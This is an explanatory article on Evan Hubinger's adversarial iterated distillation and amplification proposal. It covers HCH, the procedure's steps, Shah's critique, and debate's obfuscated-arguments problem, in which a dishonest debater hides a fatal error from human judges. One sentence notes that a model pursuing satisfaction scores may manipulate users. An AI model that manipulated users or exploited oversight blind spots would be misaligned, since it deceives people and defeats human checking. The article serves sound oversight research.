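# Hubinger's Proposal for Adversarial Iterated Distillation and Amplification

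## Iterated amplification and the problem of scarce human answers

Adversarial iterated distillation and amplification is a procedure for training an AI model to answer questions that are too hard for its human trainers unaided. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it in a short and very mathematical post, *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* (2019). The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, linked to the post on 18 April 2019. Hubinger later became head of alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, after working at OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

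Hubinger's proposal builds on Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a training scheme in which a human and a model answer hard questions together and the model then learns to imitate the result. Hubinger adds a second model, the adversary, whose scores determine which questions a human has to work through. The idea came out of a conversation with Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of a rival scheme called debate, and Buck Shlegeris, who had worked with Christiano on the first implementation of IDA. The proposal combines these two lines of work.

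Hubinger suspected that Christiano had already thought of most or all of the ideas in the proposal, and he offered the post mainly as an exercise in specifying an implementation carefully. He warned that "this is not a proposal for how to build an aligned AGI" (an artificial general intelligence that does what its operators want), because he saw many remaining problems that would stop the proposal from working. His stated goal was only to show how a debate-like adversary could improve the amplification half of Christiano's scheme.

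### How iterated amplification works

Training a model requires some way to tell good output from bad. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can check the labels on photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither method works, such as designing a transit system or setting economic policy. No single person can take in enough of the problem to judge a proposal, and waiting ten years to see how the buses run yields very little data. Developers in that position tend to use a proxy that is easy to measure, such as user satisfaction, but a model that pursues satisfaction scores hard enough may manipulate users into giving high ratings.

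IDA builds the missing signal from smaller judgements that people can make. Suppose the question is whether to repair a ten-year-old car or replace it. In the amplification step, the human in the training process, H, asks the model what the old car will cost over the next three years and what a replacement would cost over the same period. H reads the two answers, allows for the nuisance of breakdowns, and answers the original question. In the distillation step, the trainers adjust the model until it gives H's final answer directly. The improved model can then help with a larger question, such as whether the household should own a car at all, in which repair-or-replace is one of the parts.

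The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H combines the parts, rather than written down. Combining them usually takes facts and value judgements, such as how important it is to avoid a breakdown on the motorway, and the hope is that the model learns those values along with the competence. At first the model's answers are random, so H works alone and can answer only the simple questions. The model learns to copy those answers, H uses them to build slightly better ones, and the model learns these in turn. The gain at each step can be small. If ten copies of the model directed by H do ten per cent better than one copy, the single copy can still learn from them. But there has to be some gain, so the whole scheme assumes that a human can coordinate several copies of the model to do better than one.

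Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) give a more formal account in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, where they compare IDA to a recursive algorithm. The model learns a base case (the answers to the easiest problems) and a recursive step (how to split a hard problem into slightly easier ones and combine the results). In their multiplication example, 384 × 19 splits into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and each of those splits again until only single digits and multiples of ten remain. After enough rounds of distillation, the model might compute 384 × 19 in a single step.

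Distillation might also fail to compress many steps of reasoning into one. A small neural network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one step, even when trained on correct answers, and Evans and colleagues add that no model can in general compress an exponentially large tree of steps into one. They find encouragement in AlphaZero, the game-playing program, whose training compresses a vast search through possible moves into a network that plays imperfectly but very well. Distillation in IDA would presumably be imperfect too.

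### Humans consulting HCH

IDA tries to approximate an ideal in which there is no distillation and questions can be split without limit. Christiano named this ideal HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". His definition, which *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018) reproduces, is roughly that a human has a question-answering machine, and the machine answers every question exactly as that same human would if the human had the machine. So the human can consult a copy, who can consult a further copy, and so on. Zhu pictures HCH as an infinite tree of people in boxes, each of whom can break up a question, pass the pieces down and get answers back instantly.

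Nobody can run such a tree. Nguyen (2020) explains in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* that the process is exponential and potentially endless, which is why IDA needs distillation. HCH also poorly describes what happens inside the trained model. Christiano and colleagues expected the model to approximate the output of an exponentially large team of humans using whatever internal method training found, which generally would not replicate the team's steps.

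The weak and strong forms of HCH differ in what the people in the boxes can send one another. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) defines weak HCH as allowing only messages of ordinary finite text. In strong HCH, a message can also contain pointers to other text of any length, which may itself contain pointers. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organisation Ought, gives the example of sorting a list of a million items. A person with fifteen minutes cannot read the whole list, so in weak HCH they cannot pass it on. With pointers, they can pass on parts of the list without reading them and look only at the few entries that matter. Zhu describes strong HCH a little differently, saying that the people in the boxes can also talk to each other directly and write to a shared memory.

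In theory, strong HCH is far more powerful than weak HCH. Hubinger analysed both in 2020, assuming that the human can carry out any polynomial-time computation (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question) and that training has produced an optimal model. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, which raised his earlier estimate, he showed that training towards weak HCH could then solve every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. Training towards strong HCH could solve every problem that any algorithm can decide. No real training run produces an optimal model, so the results rank the two ideals but are of little use for predicting what actual models can do.

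The 2019 proposal approximates something closer to the weak form because its questions and answers are natural-language text. It also allows only two subquestions at a time. Hubinger made both choices to keep the presentation simple and was confident that he could drop them.

### The 2018 experiments

When Hubinger wrote his proposal, IDA had one published test. Christiano and colleagues had tried it on five toy problems, each consisting of questions about a body of facts, such as a network of points and links. In place of a human, they used a hard-coded algorithm for splitting each kind of question into subquestions. The algorithm could look up elementary facts, such as whether a link joins two given points, but had to get all other answers from the model.

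| Task | Question | How it splits | Calls to the stand-in for H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does a shuffle of 64 items send a given item after *k* repetitions? | Do half the repetitions, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of one variable among 64 linked definitions? | Evaluate the two variables in its definition, then combine them | 6,000 |
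| Union find | Which label belongs to the cluster that contains a given point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Find the first step and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

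Although H was hard-coded, the researchers used it sparingly because it stood in for a person. They trained a predictor, H′, to take its place most of the time. Four processes ran in parallel. In the first, H answered randomly drawn questions with the model's help, and the system recorded all of H's subquestions and answers. The second trained H′ to predict them. In the third, H′ did H's job on a much larger supply of questions, and the fourth trained the model on the resulting answers. H′ needed constant retraining because the model's answers kept changing, and H′ had to predict how H would respond to the new ones.

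Amplification and distillation ran continuously here, not in the separate rounds that the name "iterated distillation and amplification" suggests. The model was trained toward a target that changed as the model improved. Christiano likewise says in a comment on Nguyen's explainer that iteration should run in parallel with ordinary training and take exactly as long.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model conventionally, on correct answers. IDA solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, though it needed about twice the computation per question because the system had to generate its own training answers. Conventional training used tens of millions of correct answers, while IDA used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, at least several hundred times fewer. A call to H is a somewhat different kind of help, since it demonstrates how to split a question or combine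 answers rather than giving the solution. On these tasks, learning how to break a problem down required far fewer examples than learning to solve it outright.

Christiano and colleagues expected the advantage to carry over to realistic tasks, though with much larger numbers, since predicting a real person's decisions might take a high-quality language model. Their experiments could not show this because every task had a known, correct way of splitting. The researchers acknowledged that the results did not show whether people can break up the messy questions that matter. In July 2019, Evans and colleagues knew of no other paper that had implemented IDA and no published work that applied it to tasks in natural language. The evidence for the method Hubinger was refining therefore came from experiments on shuffles and small graphs in which no human took part.

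### Which questions the human should see

Having a person answer every question becomes impractical as the tree gets deeper. If every question splits in two for ten levels, the tree holds 2,047 questions. At fifteen minutes each, the time Ought allots a worker for one short task, a single top-level answer would take about 512 hours of work. Twenty levels would take over half a million hours, or about 260 working years.

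Distillation removes most of this burden if the model is already good at the lower questions, because H then only has to make the top split and combine two answers. But if the model gets a lower question wrong, its mistake can end up in H's answer and then in the training data. The remedy is for a human to work through that lower question properly, so it matters a great deal which questions in the tree humans spend their time on.

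The 2018 experiments avoided this problem by giving H random questions from distributions that the researchers had designed so that every subquestion would also come up reasonably often. This is feasible for shortest-path problems, but nobody has such a distribution for questions in natural language. A person answering randomly drawn questions would also spend much of their time on ones the model already gets right.

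Ought ran into a related problem. One of its designs keeps every question in the tree open for later improvement, so at any moment there are many places where a human could usefully work. Each worker sees only one small piece of the tree, so an algorithm has to choose among them, and Ought thought the choice might have a big effect on efficiency in practice. Its fallback was to loop over every question repeatedly, which may be good enough in theory but doesn't save human work. Ought also considered giving each question a budget of human calls to divide among its subquestions. This caps the total, but someone still has to decide how much each branch gets.

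Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, suggests a way to make the choice. Two models argue before a human judge, and each is rewarded for winning. Suppose one of them maintains that repairing the old car is cheaper. The other can reply that the estimate leaves out a worn gearbox, without contesting the insurance, fuel and tyres, and the judge then has one thing to check. Since each debater gains by exposing the weakest point in the other's case, the argument follows a single path down the tree of subquestions. In the ten-level tree, that means about ten questions instead of 2,047, provided the opponent finds the weak point.

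According to Christiano and colleagues, debate differs from IDA in who answers the subquestions. In IDA, an independent copy of the model answers each one, whereas in debate the answers come from a debater rewarded in training for defending a particular conclusion. Hubinger kept IDA's independent answers and took from debate only the use of an opponent to point out the part worth examining. His adversary predicts how good the model's answer to each subquestion is, and the human works through the subquestion whose answer has the lower predicted score. The adversary does not argue for a conclusion. It also does not search for inputs that make the model misbehave, as the different adversary in Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) does.

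## The training procedure, step by step

The procedure involves the human H and two models. ML learns to answer questions, and Adv, the adversary, learns to predict how good ML's answers are. In *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA*, Hubinger defines three versions of each. The base version covers answering a question directly. The fan-out version covers the first step on a new question, which is either to answer it immediately or to split it into two subquestions. The fan-in version covers the step after both subquestions have answers, which is either to combine them into an answer to the original question or to ask two more subquestions.

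| | H | ML | Adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Answers a question | Predicts the answer | Scores ML's answer |
| Fan-out | Answers a question or splits it in two | Predicts what H would do with the question | Scores ML's fan-out |
| Fan-in | Reads two sub-answers, then answers the original question or asks two more | Predicts what H would do with the sub-answers | Scores ML's fan-in |

The six functions in the ML and Adv columns come from only two models. To get ML's fan-out, the trainers ask ML what to do with a question such as "Should we repair the car or replace it?", and ML outputs either an answer or a pair of subquestions. For fan-in, they ask ML how to turn two sub-answers into an answer to the original question. They get Adv's fan-out and fan-in by rewording questions to Adv in the same way. Training ML to split questions therefore changes the same network that answers them.

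ML outputs an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and a separate language model that has already been trained turns it into a probability for each possible next character. Multiplying the probabilities of each character in an answer, and of the answer ending there, gives the probability of the whole answer. If "n" has a 60% chance of coming first, "o" has a 90% chance of following it, and the answer then has a 95% chance of ending, the probability of "no" is about 51%. The trainers can therefore calculate a probability for any answer a person might write and measure how far off ML was. For pairs of subquestions, Hubinger also requires both orders to be equally likely, since the order in which H writes them doesn't matter.

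### Amplification

The amplification phase has five steps:

1. Draw a question Q, either from the training distribution or from the output of some adversary.
2. H does the fan-out for Q. If H gives an answer, the run ends with that answer. Otherwise H writes two subquestions, SQ₁ and SQ₂.
3. ML answers both subquestions and Adv scores the two answers. Call the scores S₁ and S₂.
4. Add a fresh random number ε to each score. Recurse on the subquestion with the lower total, which means going back to step 2 with that subquestion in place of Q. For the other subquestion, accept ML's answer.
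5. H does the fan-in for Q, using the two sub-answers. If H gives an answer, the run ends with it. Otherwise H writes two new subquestions, and the procedure returns to step 3.

In the example of the household with the ten-year-old car, H splits the question of whether to repair or replace it into what a replacement would cost over three years (SQ₁) and what the old car would cost over the same period (SQ₂). ML answers £9,000 for the replacement and £3,000 for the old car. Adv scores these answers −0.4 and −2.1, where a score closer to zero is better. If the old car's answer still has the lower score after the noise is added, the procedure accepts the £9,000 unchecked and starts again with SQ₂ as its question.

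H splits that question into running costs and repairs. ML's answer about repairs gets the lower total, and this time H can answer without splitting because a garage has quoted £2,400. H adds this to ML's figure of £2,600 for running costs and gets £5,000, well above ML's original £3,000. H then returns to the top-level question, compares £5,000 with £9,000 and can now answer "repair". The run takes five human decisions: two splits, one direct answer and two combinations. No human has looked into the replacement's price or the old car's running costs.

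H might instead want to ask more questions before answering, such as how likely the old car is to break down and how much the household would pay to avoid that. Adv then scores ML's answers to these two questions, and H works through one of them. In Hubinger's description, the fan-in step takes only the latest pair of subquestions and their answers, so H would have to include the earlier result in the wording of a subquestion, for instance by asking whether saving £4,000 is worth the risk of a breakdown.

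For every pair of subquestions, H works through exactly one, even if both of ML's answers were already good. Rohin Shah, who wrote about the post for the Alignment Newsletter, suggested that H should work through neither, one or both, depending on the scores. The five steps also don't limit how deep a run can go. Hubinger expects the procedure to produce an answer eventually, which requires H to reach questions easy enough to answer without help.

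An adversary may generate inputs only in step 1 of the proposal. Adv cannot do this because it only outputs scores, and Hubinger does not specify how to train a model that could. The rest of the procedure works just as well with ordinary training questions.

### Why the choice is partly random

Without the noise in step 4, H would always work through the subquestion with the lower score. Hubinger draws the noise from the Gumbel distribution, which can be generated by picking a number U at random between 0 and 1 and calculating −ln(−ln U). Comparing scores after adding this noise gives Boltzmann exploration, a common way of choosing at random, with odds that depend exponentially on the scores.

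Hubinger leaves the scale of the noise open. At the standard scale of one, the probabilities are easy to work out. The procedure recurses on SQ₂ when S₂ + ε₂ is less than S₁ + ε₁, or in other words when ε₂ − ε₁ is less than S₁ − S₂. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows the logistic distribution, so

P(recurse on SQ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(S₂ − S₁)).

In the car example, S₂ − S₁ is −2.1 + 0.4 = −1.7, and exp(−1.7) is about 0.18, so H works through the old car's costs with probability 1/1.18, or about 85%. In the other 15% of runs, H works through the replacement's costs, although ML's answer about those costs has the better score. If the scores were equal, each choice would have a 50% probability. A gap of 3 would raise the probability of working through the old car's costs to about 95%.

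For example, suppose U is 0.5 for the replacement and 0.8 for the old car. The noise is then 0.37 and 1.50, the totals are −0.03 and −0.60, and H works through the old car's costs. If U for the old car had been 0.9, its noise would have been 2.25 and its total 0.15, and H would have worked on the replacement instead.

Some randomness is useful because Adv can be wrong. Suppose ML badly underestimates the price of replacement cars, but Adv gives those estimates high scores. If H always worked through the lower-scored answer, H might never examine a replacement estimate, and neither model would get the human answer that could correct it. The risk is greatest early in training, when Adv's scores carry little information. The noise gives every subquestion that comes up some chance of H's attention, though a very small one if the gap in scores is large.

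The drawback is that the human sometimes goes to the wrong subquestion, and these errors add up in a deep tree. If the gap is 1.7 at each of ten levels, the procedure picks the lower-scored subquestion all ten times in only about 19% of runs. Halving the scale of the noise raises that to about 72%, but also makes it harder to discover where Adv is mistaken. Another known weakness of Boltzmann exploration is that it doesn't account for how certain each score is, so a score of −0.4 based on hundreds of similar questions has the same effect as one that is little more than a guess.

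Picking the lowest noisy score gives the exact Boltzmann probabilities for two subquestions, but not for three or more. Allowing more than two would require a small change to the formula. The procedure would have to reverse the sign of the scores before adding the noise, then pick the highest total. Hubinger later cited the post in *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020) as an example of how to decide at random whether a call is worth making.

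### What each model learns

After a run, the trainers calculate six losses, one for each version of ML and Adv. A loss measures how far a model's output was from its target, and training adjusts the model to reduce that loss. The target for ML's base version is the final answer to the question. ML's fan-out learns to predict how H responded on first seeing the question, and its fan-in learns to predict what H did with the sub-answers. Since the fan-out and fan-in versions are calls to the base models, the six losses train only two networks.

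ML can learn from sub-questions as well as from the top-level question. For example, working through the old car's costs gives an answer of £5,000, which ML can learn from. It can't learn from the question of the replacement's cost, because the only answer to that came from ML itself.

Adv learns to predict the negative of ML's loss. A good answer has a small loss, so its score should be close to zero, and a bad answer should have a strongly negative score. If ML's loss on the old car's costs is 2.3, the ideal score is −2.3. Adv's score was −2.1, so its error is the score plus the loss, −2.1 + 2.3 = 0.2.

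Shah took this sum for a typo because a prediction error is normally a difference. Hubinger replied that Adv predicts the negative of the loss. He admitted that this was confusing and said he should probably switch it. The convention has the advantage that a higher score means a better answer, which matches his definition of Adv.

An answer's score predicts how closely the answer will agree with the one the procedure produces, which may itself be wrong. If H holds a mistaken belief and ML has learned to repeat it, ML's loss will be small and Adv will learn to give the mistake a high score.

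The length and wording of answers can also affect the scores. A common loss for a model that outputs probabilities is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the target. With this loss, a score of −0.4 would mean Adv predicts that ML gave the target answer a probability of about 67%, and −2.1 would mean about 12%. These figures are plausible for short answers such as "yes" or a price. But if ML gives each character of a 50-character answer a 90% probability, the whole answer has a probability of only about 0.5%, which corresponds to a score of −5.3. Adv's scores would then lead H to choose questions with long answers, or with many acceptable wordings, even where ML's answers were good. An implementation using this loss would need a correction, such as dividing the loss by the length of the answer or having H choose answers from a fixed list.

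### Distillation without the human

In Hubinger's procedure, ML already learns to imitate H's answers during amplification. The distillation phase trains ML further, without human involvement, to imitate its own tree of subquestions.

The distillation step begins by drawing a question the same way amplification does. ML's fan-out either answers the question or splits it in two. If it splits, ML answers both subquestions directly, without recursing or using scores from Adv to choose between them. ML's fan-in then combines the answers or asks two more subquestions, which ML also answers directly. Finally, the trainers adjust ML to give the resulting answer in one step, and they train Adv at the same time.

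Suppose ML now gives £5,000 for the old car and £9,000 for the replacement, but still answers "replace" when asked the top question directly. Its fan-in, which has learned from H how to weigh two costs, gives "repair". Distillation then trains the direct answer towards "repair". Each pass goes only one level down, but ML's answers to the subquestions may already reflect earlier distillation, so over many passes the direct answers can draw on deeper trees.

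Hubinger told Shah that this phase is meant to provide more training without more calls to H. It can make ML's direct answers agree with the answers ML would reach by splitting the question, but it cannot correct a mistake that appears in both. If ML wrongly estimates that replacement cars cost £2,000, its tree will use that figure too. Adv then gets its training signal from the agreement between two outputs of the same model, so it may learn to give the mistake a good score. Only a human who works through the price of replacement cars can correct the mistake.

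### Iteration and the confidence threshold

Amplification compares two scores, so H always has work to do, however good ML has become. In the iteration phase, Hubinger introduces a fixed confidence threshold, α. He runs the amplification procedure again, but replaces H and its fan-out and fan-in versions with H′, H′ fan-out and H′ fan-in. In each of these, ML can replace the human when Adv's score gives enough confidence in ML's output. Otherwise the human does the work.

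Suppose α is −1 and ML proposes splitting the repair-or-replace question into the same two costs as before. If Adv scores this split −0.3, which is above α, the procedure uses it without consulting H. If Adv then scores ML's way of combining the two costs −1.8, which is below α, H has to combine them. The five amplification steps only use Adv's scores for answers, but Adv also needs fan-out and fan-in versions, because it has to predict how well ML splits questions and combines sub-answers before ML can take over that work from H.

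The threshold α controls how much the human does. Losses are normally zero or more, so scores are normally zero or less. An α of zero would therefore send almost everything to H, while a very low α would leave almost everything to ML. The right setting depends on how accurate Adv is, because bad answers that Adv scores highly can pass the threshold and become training targets for ML.

Hubinger therefore leaves iteration until Adv has had some training. He agreed with Shah that iteration could become part of the amplification procedure, but he thought the trainers would then probably have to adjust α over time, since Adv "starts out really bad". They might begin with a high threshold and lower it as Adv improves. He expected a separate iteration phase to need no such schedule, because Adv would already perform well by then and the balance between H and ML would shift by itself as Adv's predictions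 got better.

In the 2018 experiments, H′ was a separate model that imitated H, and Christiano and colleagues had no score to determine when it was good enough to replace H. In Hubinger's version, ML itself learns to do H's job, and H′ is a rule for choosing between ML and the human. Christiano and colleagues had already noted that a sufficiently sophisticated model might take over finding useful subquestions.

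### How the procedure differs from Christiano's practice

In the 2018 experiments, each run went only one level down. H asked a fixed number of subquestions, seeing each answer before choosing the next, and then answered the original question. The model answered every subquestion directly, so a mistake about repair costs would remain until later training on repair questions corrected it. Hubinger's procedure can trace such a mistake several levels down within a single run, and H then uses the corrected figure in the answers at every level above.

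The proposal also brings back separate rounds, which Christiano had moved away from by 2019. Hubinger's amplification, distillation and iteration can run one after another. But his amplification phase already trains ML while H is using it, so H can use what ML has learned on the next questions without waiting for a distillation round. Hubinger wrote that distillation "isn't strictly necessary" and that in practice one might use the amplification procedure without it.

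## Whether the adversary saves human effort and finds errors

Hubinger expected the adversary to help ML learn more from each human answer during training, because H would work on the questions where ML is weakest. He hoped this would make IDA more competitive with other training methods. He also expected Adv's scores to help people find mistakes in ML's reasoning without reading all of it, which he hoped would make IDA safer.

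### What a single path costs

In a tree where every question splits in two for ten levels, H handles 1,023 questions twice, once to split the question and once to combine the answers. H handles each of the 1,024 questions at the bottom once, which brings the total to 3,070 calls. If H follows a single path instead, it makes ten splits, ten combinations and one direct answer, or 21 calls. Each further level roughly doubles the number of calls for the full tree but adds only two for the path.

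Saving human effort leaves most of the tree unexamined. Of its 2,047 questions, H works through 11 and ML answers ten directly. The other 2,026 never come up, and a single ML answer near the top replaces a branch of 1,023 questions. Early in training, ML's answers are poor. If each of the ten has a 70% chance of being right, all ten are right in only about 3% of runs. Some mistakes won't affect H's conclusion, but those that do will also affect the answer ML learns from. Adv offers little protection at this stage because its scores are poor too.

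The figure of 3,070 also overstates the saving, since nobody was planning to have humans work through whole trees. The 2018 experiments went only one level down, which takes two calls if each question splits once into two. With the effort of one deep run, H could do ten shallow runs on ten different questions. The deep run is more useful only if it finds mistakes that the shallow runs would miss, so the saving depends on how well Adv chooses. *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* describes this as a use of active learning, in which a system picks the examples that people label.

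### Shah's simpler version

Rohin Shah liked the idea but thought the distillation and iteration phases were redundant. As he understood it, the phases are kept separate so that amplification involves no machine learning, which avoids the difficulties of a model learning from its own earlier output. Hubinger's proposal trains a model during amplification anyway, so it already faces those difficulties.

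Shah proposed that the trainers flip a separate biased coin for each subquestion, so that H could take neither, one or both. H works through the subquestion if the coin comes up heads, and otherwise the procedure accepts ML's answer. Shah suggested setting the bias by comparing Adv's score with the threshold α, after adding random noise to both. If Adv rates both answers highly, H only has to combine them, and Shah thought this would serve the same purpose as the distillation phase.

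Hubinger defended distillation as a way to train more without calling H, and he was open to merging iteration into amplification if α changed gradually. Shah agreed that a gradual schedule could make sense, and answered that his version could save as many calls as the trainers wanted, because they could tune α until few subquestions went to H. Shah's version doesn't quite replace distillation, though, because H still splits the top question and combines the answers, which takes two calls, while a distillation pass takes none.

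Flipping a separate coin for each subquestion also makes the amount of human work harder to control. In the ten-level tree, if each subquestion has a 50% chance of going to H, H works through 11 questions on average, the same as under Hubinger's original rule, which never sends H down more than one branch at a time. At 30% the average is about 2.5, and at 90% it is about 800. A gradual schedule would start with a high threshold, while Adv is unreliable, so H could have an enormous amount of work early on.

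Shah also complained that the post was hard to read and estimated that fifteen minutes of extra explanation would have saved him more than fifteen minutes of reading.

In 2020, Hubinger reused the idea as a rule for deciding when to consult the human. In *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, the debaters are copies of the amplified model (a human with access to the model), so a literal implementation would need a human for every argument. Hubinger lets the model replace the human in some of these calls and cites the 2019 post as one way to choose which. In a footnote to *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger makes the same suggestion for ordinary IDA, where the model can take the human's place a fixed fraction of the time, or more often when it is confident. In both cases the choice is whether to call the human for a particular question, as with Shah's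 coins, and Hubinger no longer mentions comparing two subquestions to find the worse answer.

### Evidence from choosing what people label

Nobody appears to have published an implementation of adversarial IDA. In the closest experiments, researchers train models to check written solutions to mathematics problems step by step. Labeling these solutions takes a lot of expert time because an expert has to read each one and find the first wrong step, so several teams have used a learned scorer to choose which solutions to label. These experiments test whether a model's scores can identify the reasoning that most needs a label. They do not test Hubinger's proposal, because they involve no tree of subquestions and the labels train the checker, not the model that wrote the solutions.

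In one of these projects, *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025), the team ran its checker several times on each solution and recorded how often it marked the same step as the first error. When the runs disagreed, the team sent the solution to human experts and used their labels to train the next version of the checker. It also sent the experts a small share of the solutions on which the runs agreed, in case the checker was overconfident. The random noise in Hubinger's procedure has a similar purpose.

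After several rounds the team had over 40,000 expert-labelled solutions. The final checker judged 71.9% of test solutions correctly by the strictest standard, which requires naming the exact step that went wrong, compared with 61.7% for the model it started from. Part of that gain comes from having more labels, so it doesn't measure how much work the selection saved.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) estimates the saving. The researchers used a small scoring model to pick out convincing solutions, most of which had wrong final answers, and found this about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions uniformly. But a larger model supplied the labels in place of people, and the selection relied on knowing which final answers were wrong. Nobody has an answer key for the questions IDA is meant to address. The researchers also tried retraining the scoring model as labels came in, but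 this became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose. That is a bad sign for Hubinger's procedure, because Adv trains continuously while its scores determine what H sees.

It can also be hard to tell whether a low score means that an answer is probably bad or that the scorer has seen too few similar cases. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) describes a scorer with several output heads, whose disagreement measures its uncertainty. The trainers skip the solutions on which the scorer is confident and have a language model label the rest. Adv could use the same technique, though in this study too the labels did not come from people.

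The savings can be much larger if the selector is reliable. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) proves that asking for worked demonstrations only where the current model fails can exponentially reduce the number needed. The proof assumes a verifier that is easy to run and can tell whether an answer is correct. Adv only predicts whether an answer is correct, and it has to learn to do so from human answers, which it is supposed to reduce the need for.

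### Finding an error with a perfect adversary

If training works perfectly, ML approximates the answers it would reach by splitting questions and consulting itself. People can then inspect an answer by asking ML how it would split the question, how it would answer each part, and so on, which unfolds a tree of questions and answers. The tree may not match how ML actually reached its answer, but it gives people a justification they can check.

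Checking a whole tree takes work proportional to n, the number of questions in it. Hubinger claimed that a perfect adversary would reduce this to work proportional to log n. If the answer at the top is wrong, Adv identifies which of the two sub-answers is wrong, and the person checking can ignore the other half of the tree. Repeating this at each level halves what remains, so ten choices lead to the bottom of a tree of 2,047 questions, and twenty are enough for a tree of over two million.

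The path's length grows logarithmically with the size of the tree only if the tree is balanced. If each split removes one small question and leaves the rest intact, the path can include about half the questions in the tree. The person also has to recognise the fault on reaching it. The fault may lie in how ML splits questions or combines answers, so Adv has to judge those steps as well as the sub-answers. For example, ML might correctly put the old car at £5,000 and the replacement at £9,000 and still answer "replace".

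*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for debate, that a judge needs to read only about log n bits to decide any question that debate can settle efficiently. One debater writes out the result of every step in a computation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. With 1,024 steps, the judge reads ten bits to learn which step the opponent chose and three more to check it. The proof assumes all-powerful debaters, so the opponent always knows where the error is. Hubinger's claim likewise assumes that Adv can find the error.

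An imperfect adversary does much worse, because one wrong turn takes the search into a part of the tree without the fault. If Adv chooses correctly 90% of the time at each level, it reaches the fault over ten levels in only 35% of searches. With 99% accuracy, it succeeds in about 90%. Choosing at random would find the fault about once in a thousand searches. Repeating the search helps only if something, such as added noise, changes the path, because a trained model gives the same answer the same score each time. If Adv's mistakes were independent from one search to the next, seven searches at 90% accuracy would find the fault about 95% of the time.

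### Errors that no one can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano found cases in which even a capable opponent does no better than chance. In experiments where people debated physics questions before human judges, they saw that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

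Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that the number is not prime. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime picks some number X and claims both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number. Splitting each range further doesn't help. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, since the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. They had no such answer for the arguments they could construct about the physics questions.

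Their general recipe is to support a doubtful answer with a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then defend that subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. An honest but complicated argument can look the same to a judge, because in both cases nearly every step the judge checks is correct and the opponent can only object that there must be a mistake somewhere.

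Barnes and Christiano thought this might be an important limitation for IDA as well as for debate. Barnes later explained that the equivalent in IDA is splitting a question into subquestions that include some the model doesn't know how to answer. People cannot always distinguish the resulting tree of subquestions from a sound one without unpacking all of it. H or ML can produce such a split by accident, even without a dishonest debater.

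For example, suppose ML predicts that the old car will run for three years without a major failure. Its tree divides the car into 128 parts over seven levels, and ML predicts that each part will last. If each part independently has a 99% chance of lasting, all 128 will last only about 28% of the time. Both halves of the car are equally likely to contain a part that fails, so Adv has no basis for scoring one lower than the other, and its choices are no better than coin flips. The logarithmic search then fails even though Adv's scores are as accurate as possible.

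Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find its flaws. The argument must be small enough to search or robust enough that it fails only when many of its steps are wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) responded in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with a protocol in which the opponent does not have to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. Alice earns a reward if she correctly predicts how Bob's new estimates conflict with his earlier ones. A human judges the last claim, and the rewards grow towards the end so that an honest Alice can recover any earlier losses.

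Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, knowing that one is false but not which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only a tenth. If she does the same at the next level, the error falls to a hundredth. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw she can't find herself. Bob's probabilities resemble Adv's scores, but Bob can defeat an argument just by doubting many of its parts. In Hubinger's procedure, the scores only direct H's attention, and one answer from each pair always goes through unchecked.

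An honest Alice is guaranteed to be able to win only if she knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a claim about the majority has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

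If no stable argument exists, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest Alice still gains little on average. This limit on dishonest gains assumes that Bob has somewhat more computation than Alice and can use the same abilities. The July 2026 version of the paper also corrects an error in the original main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

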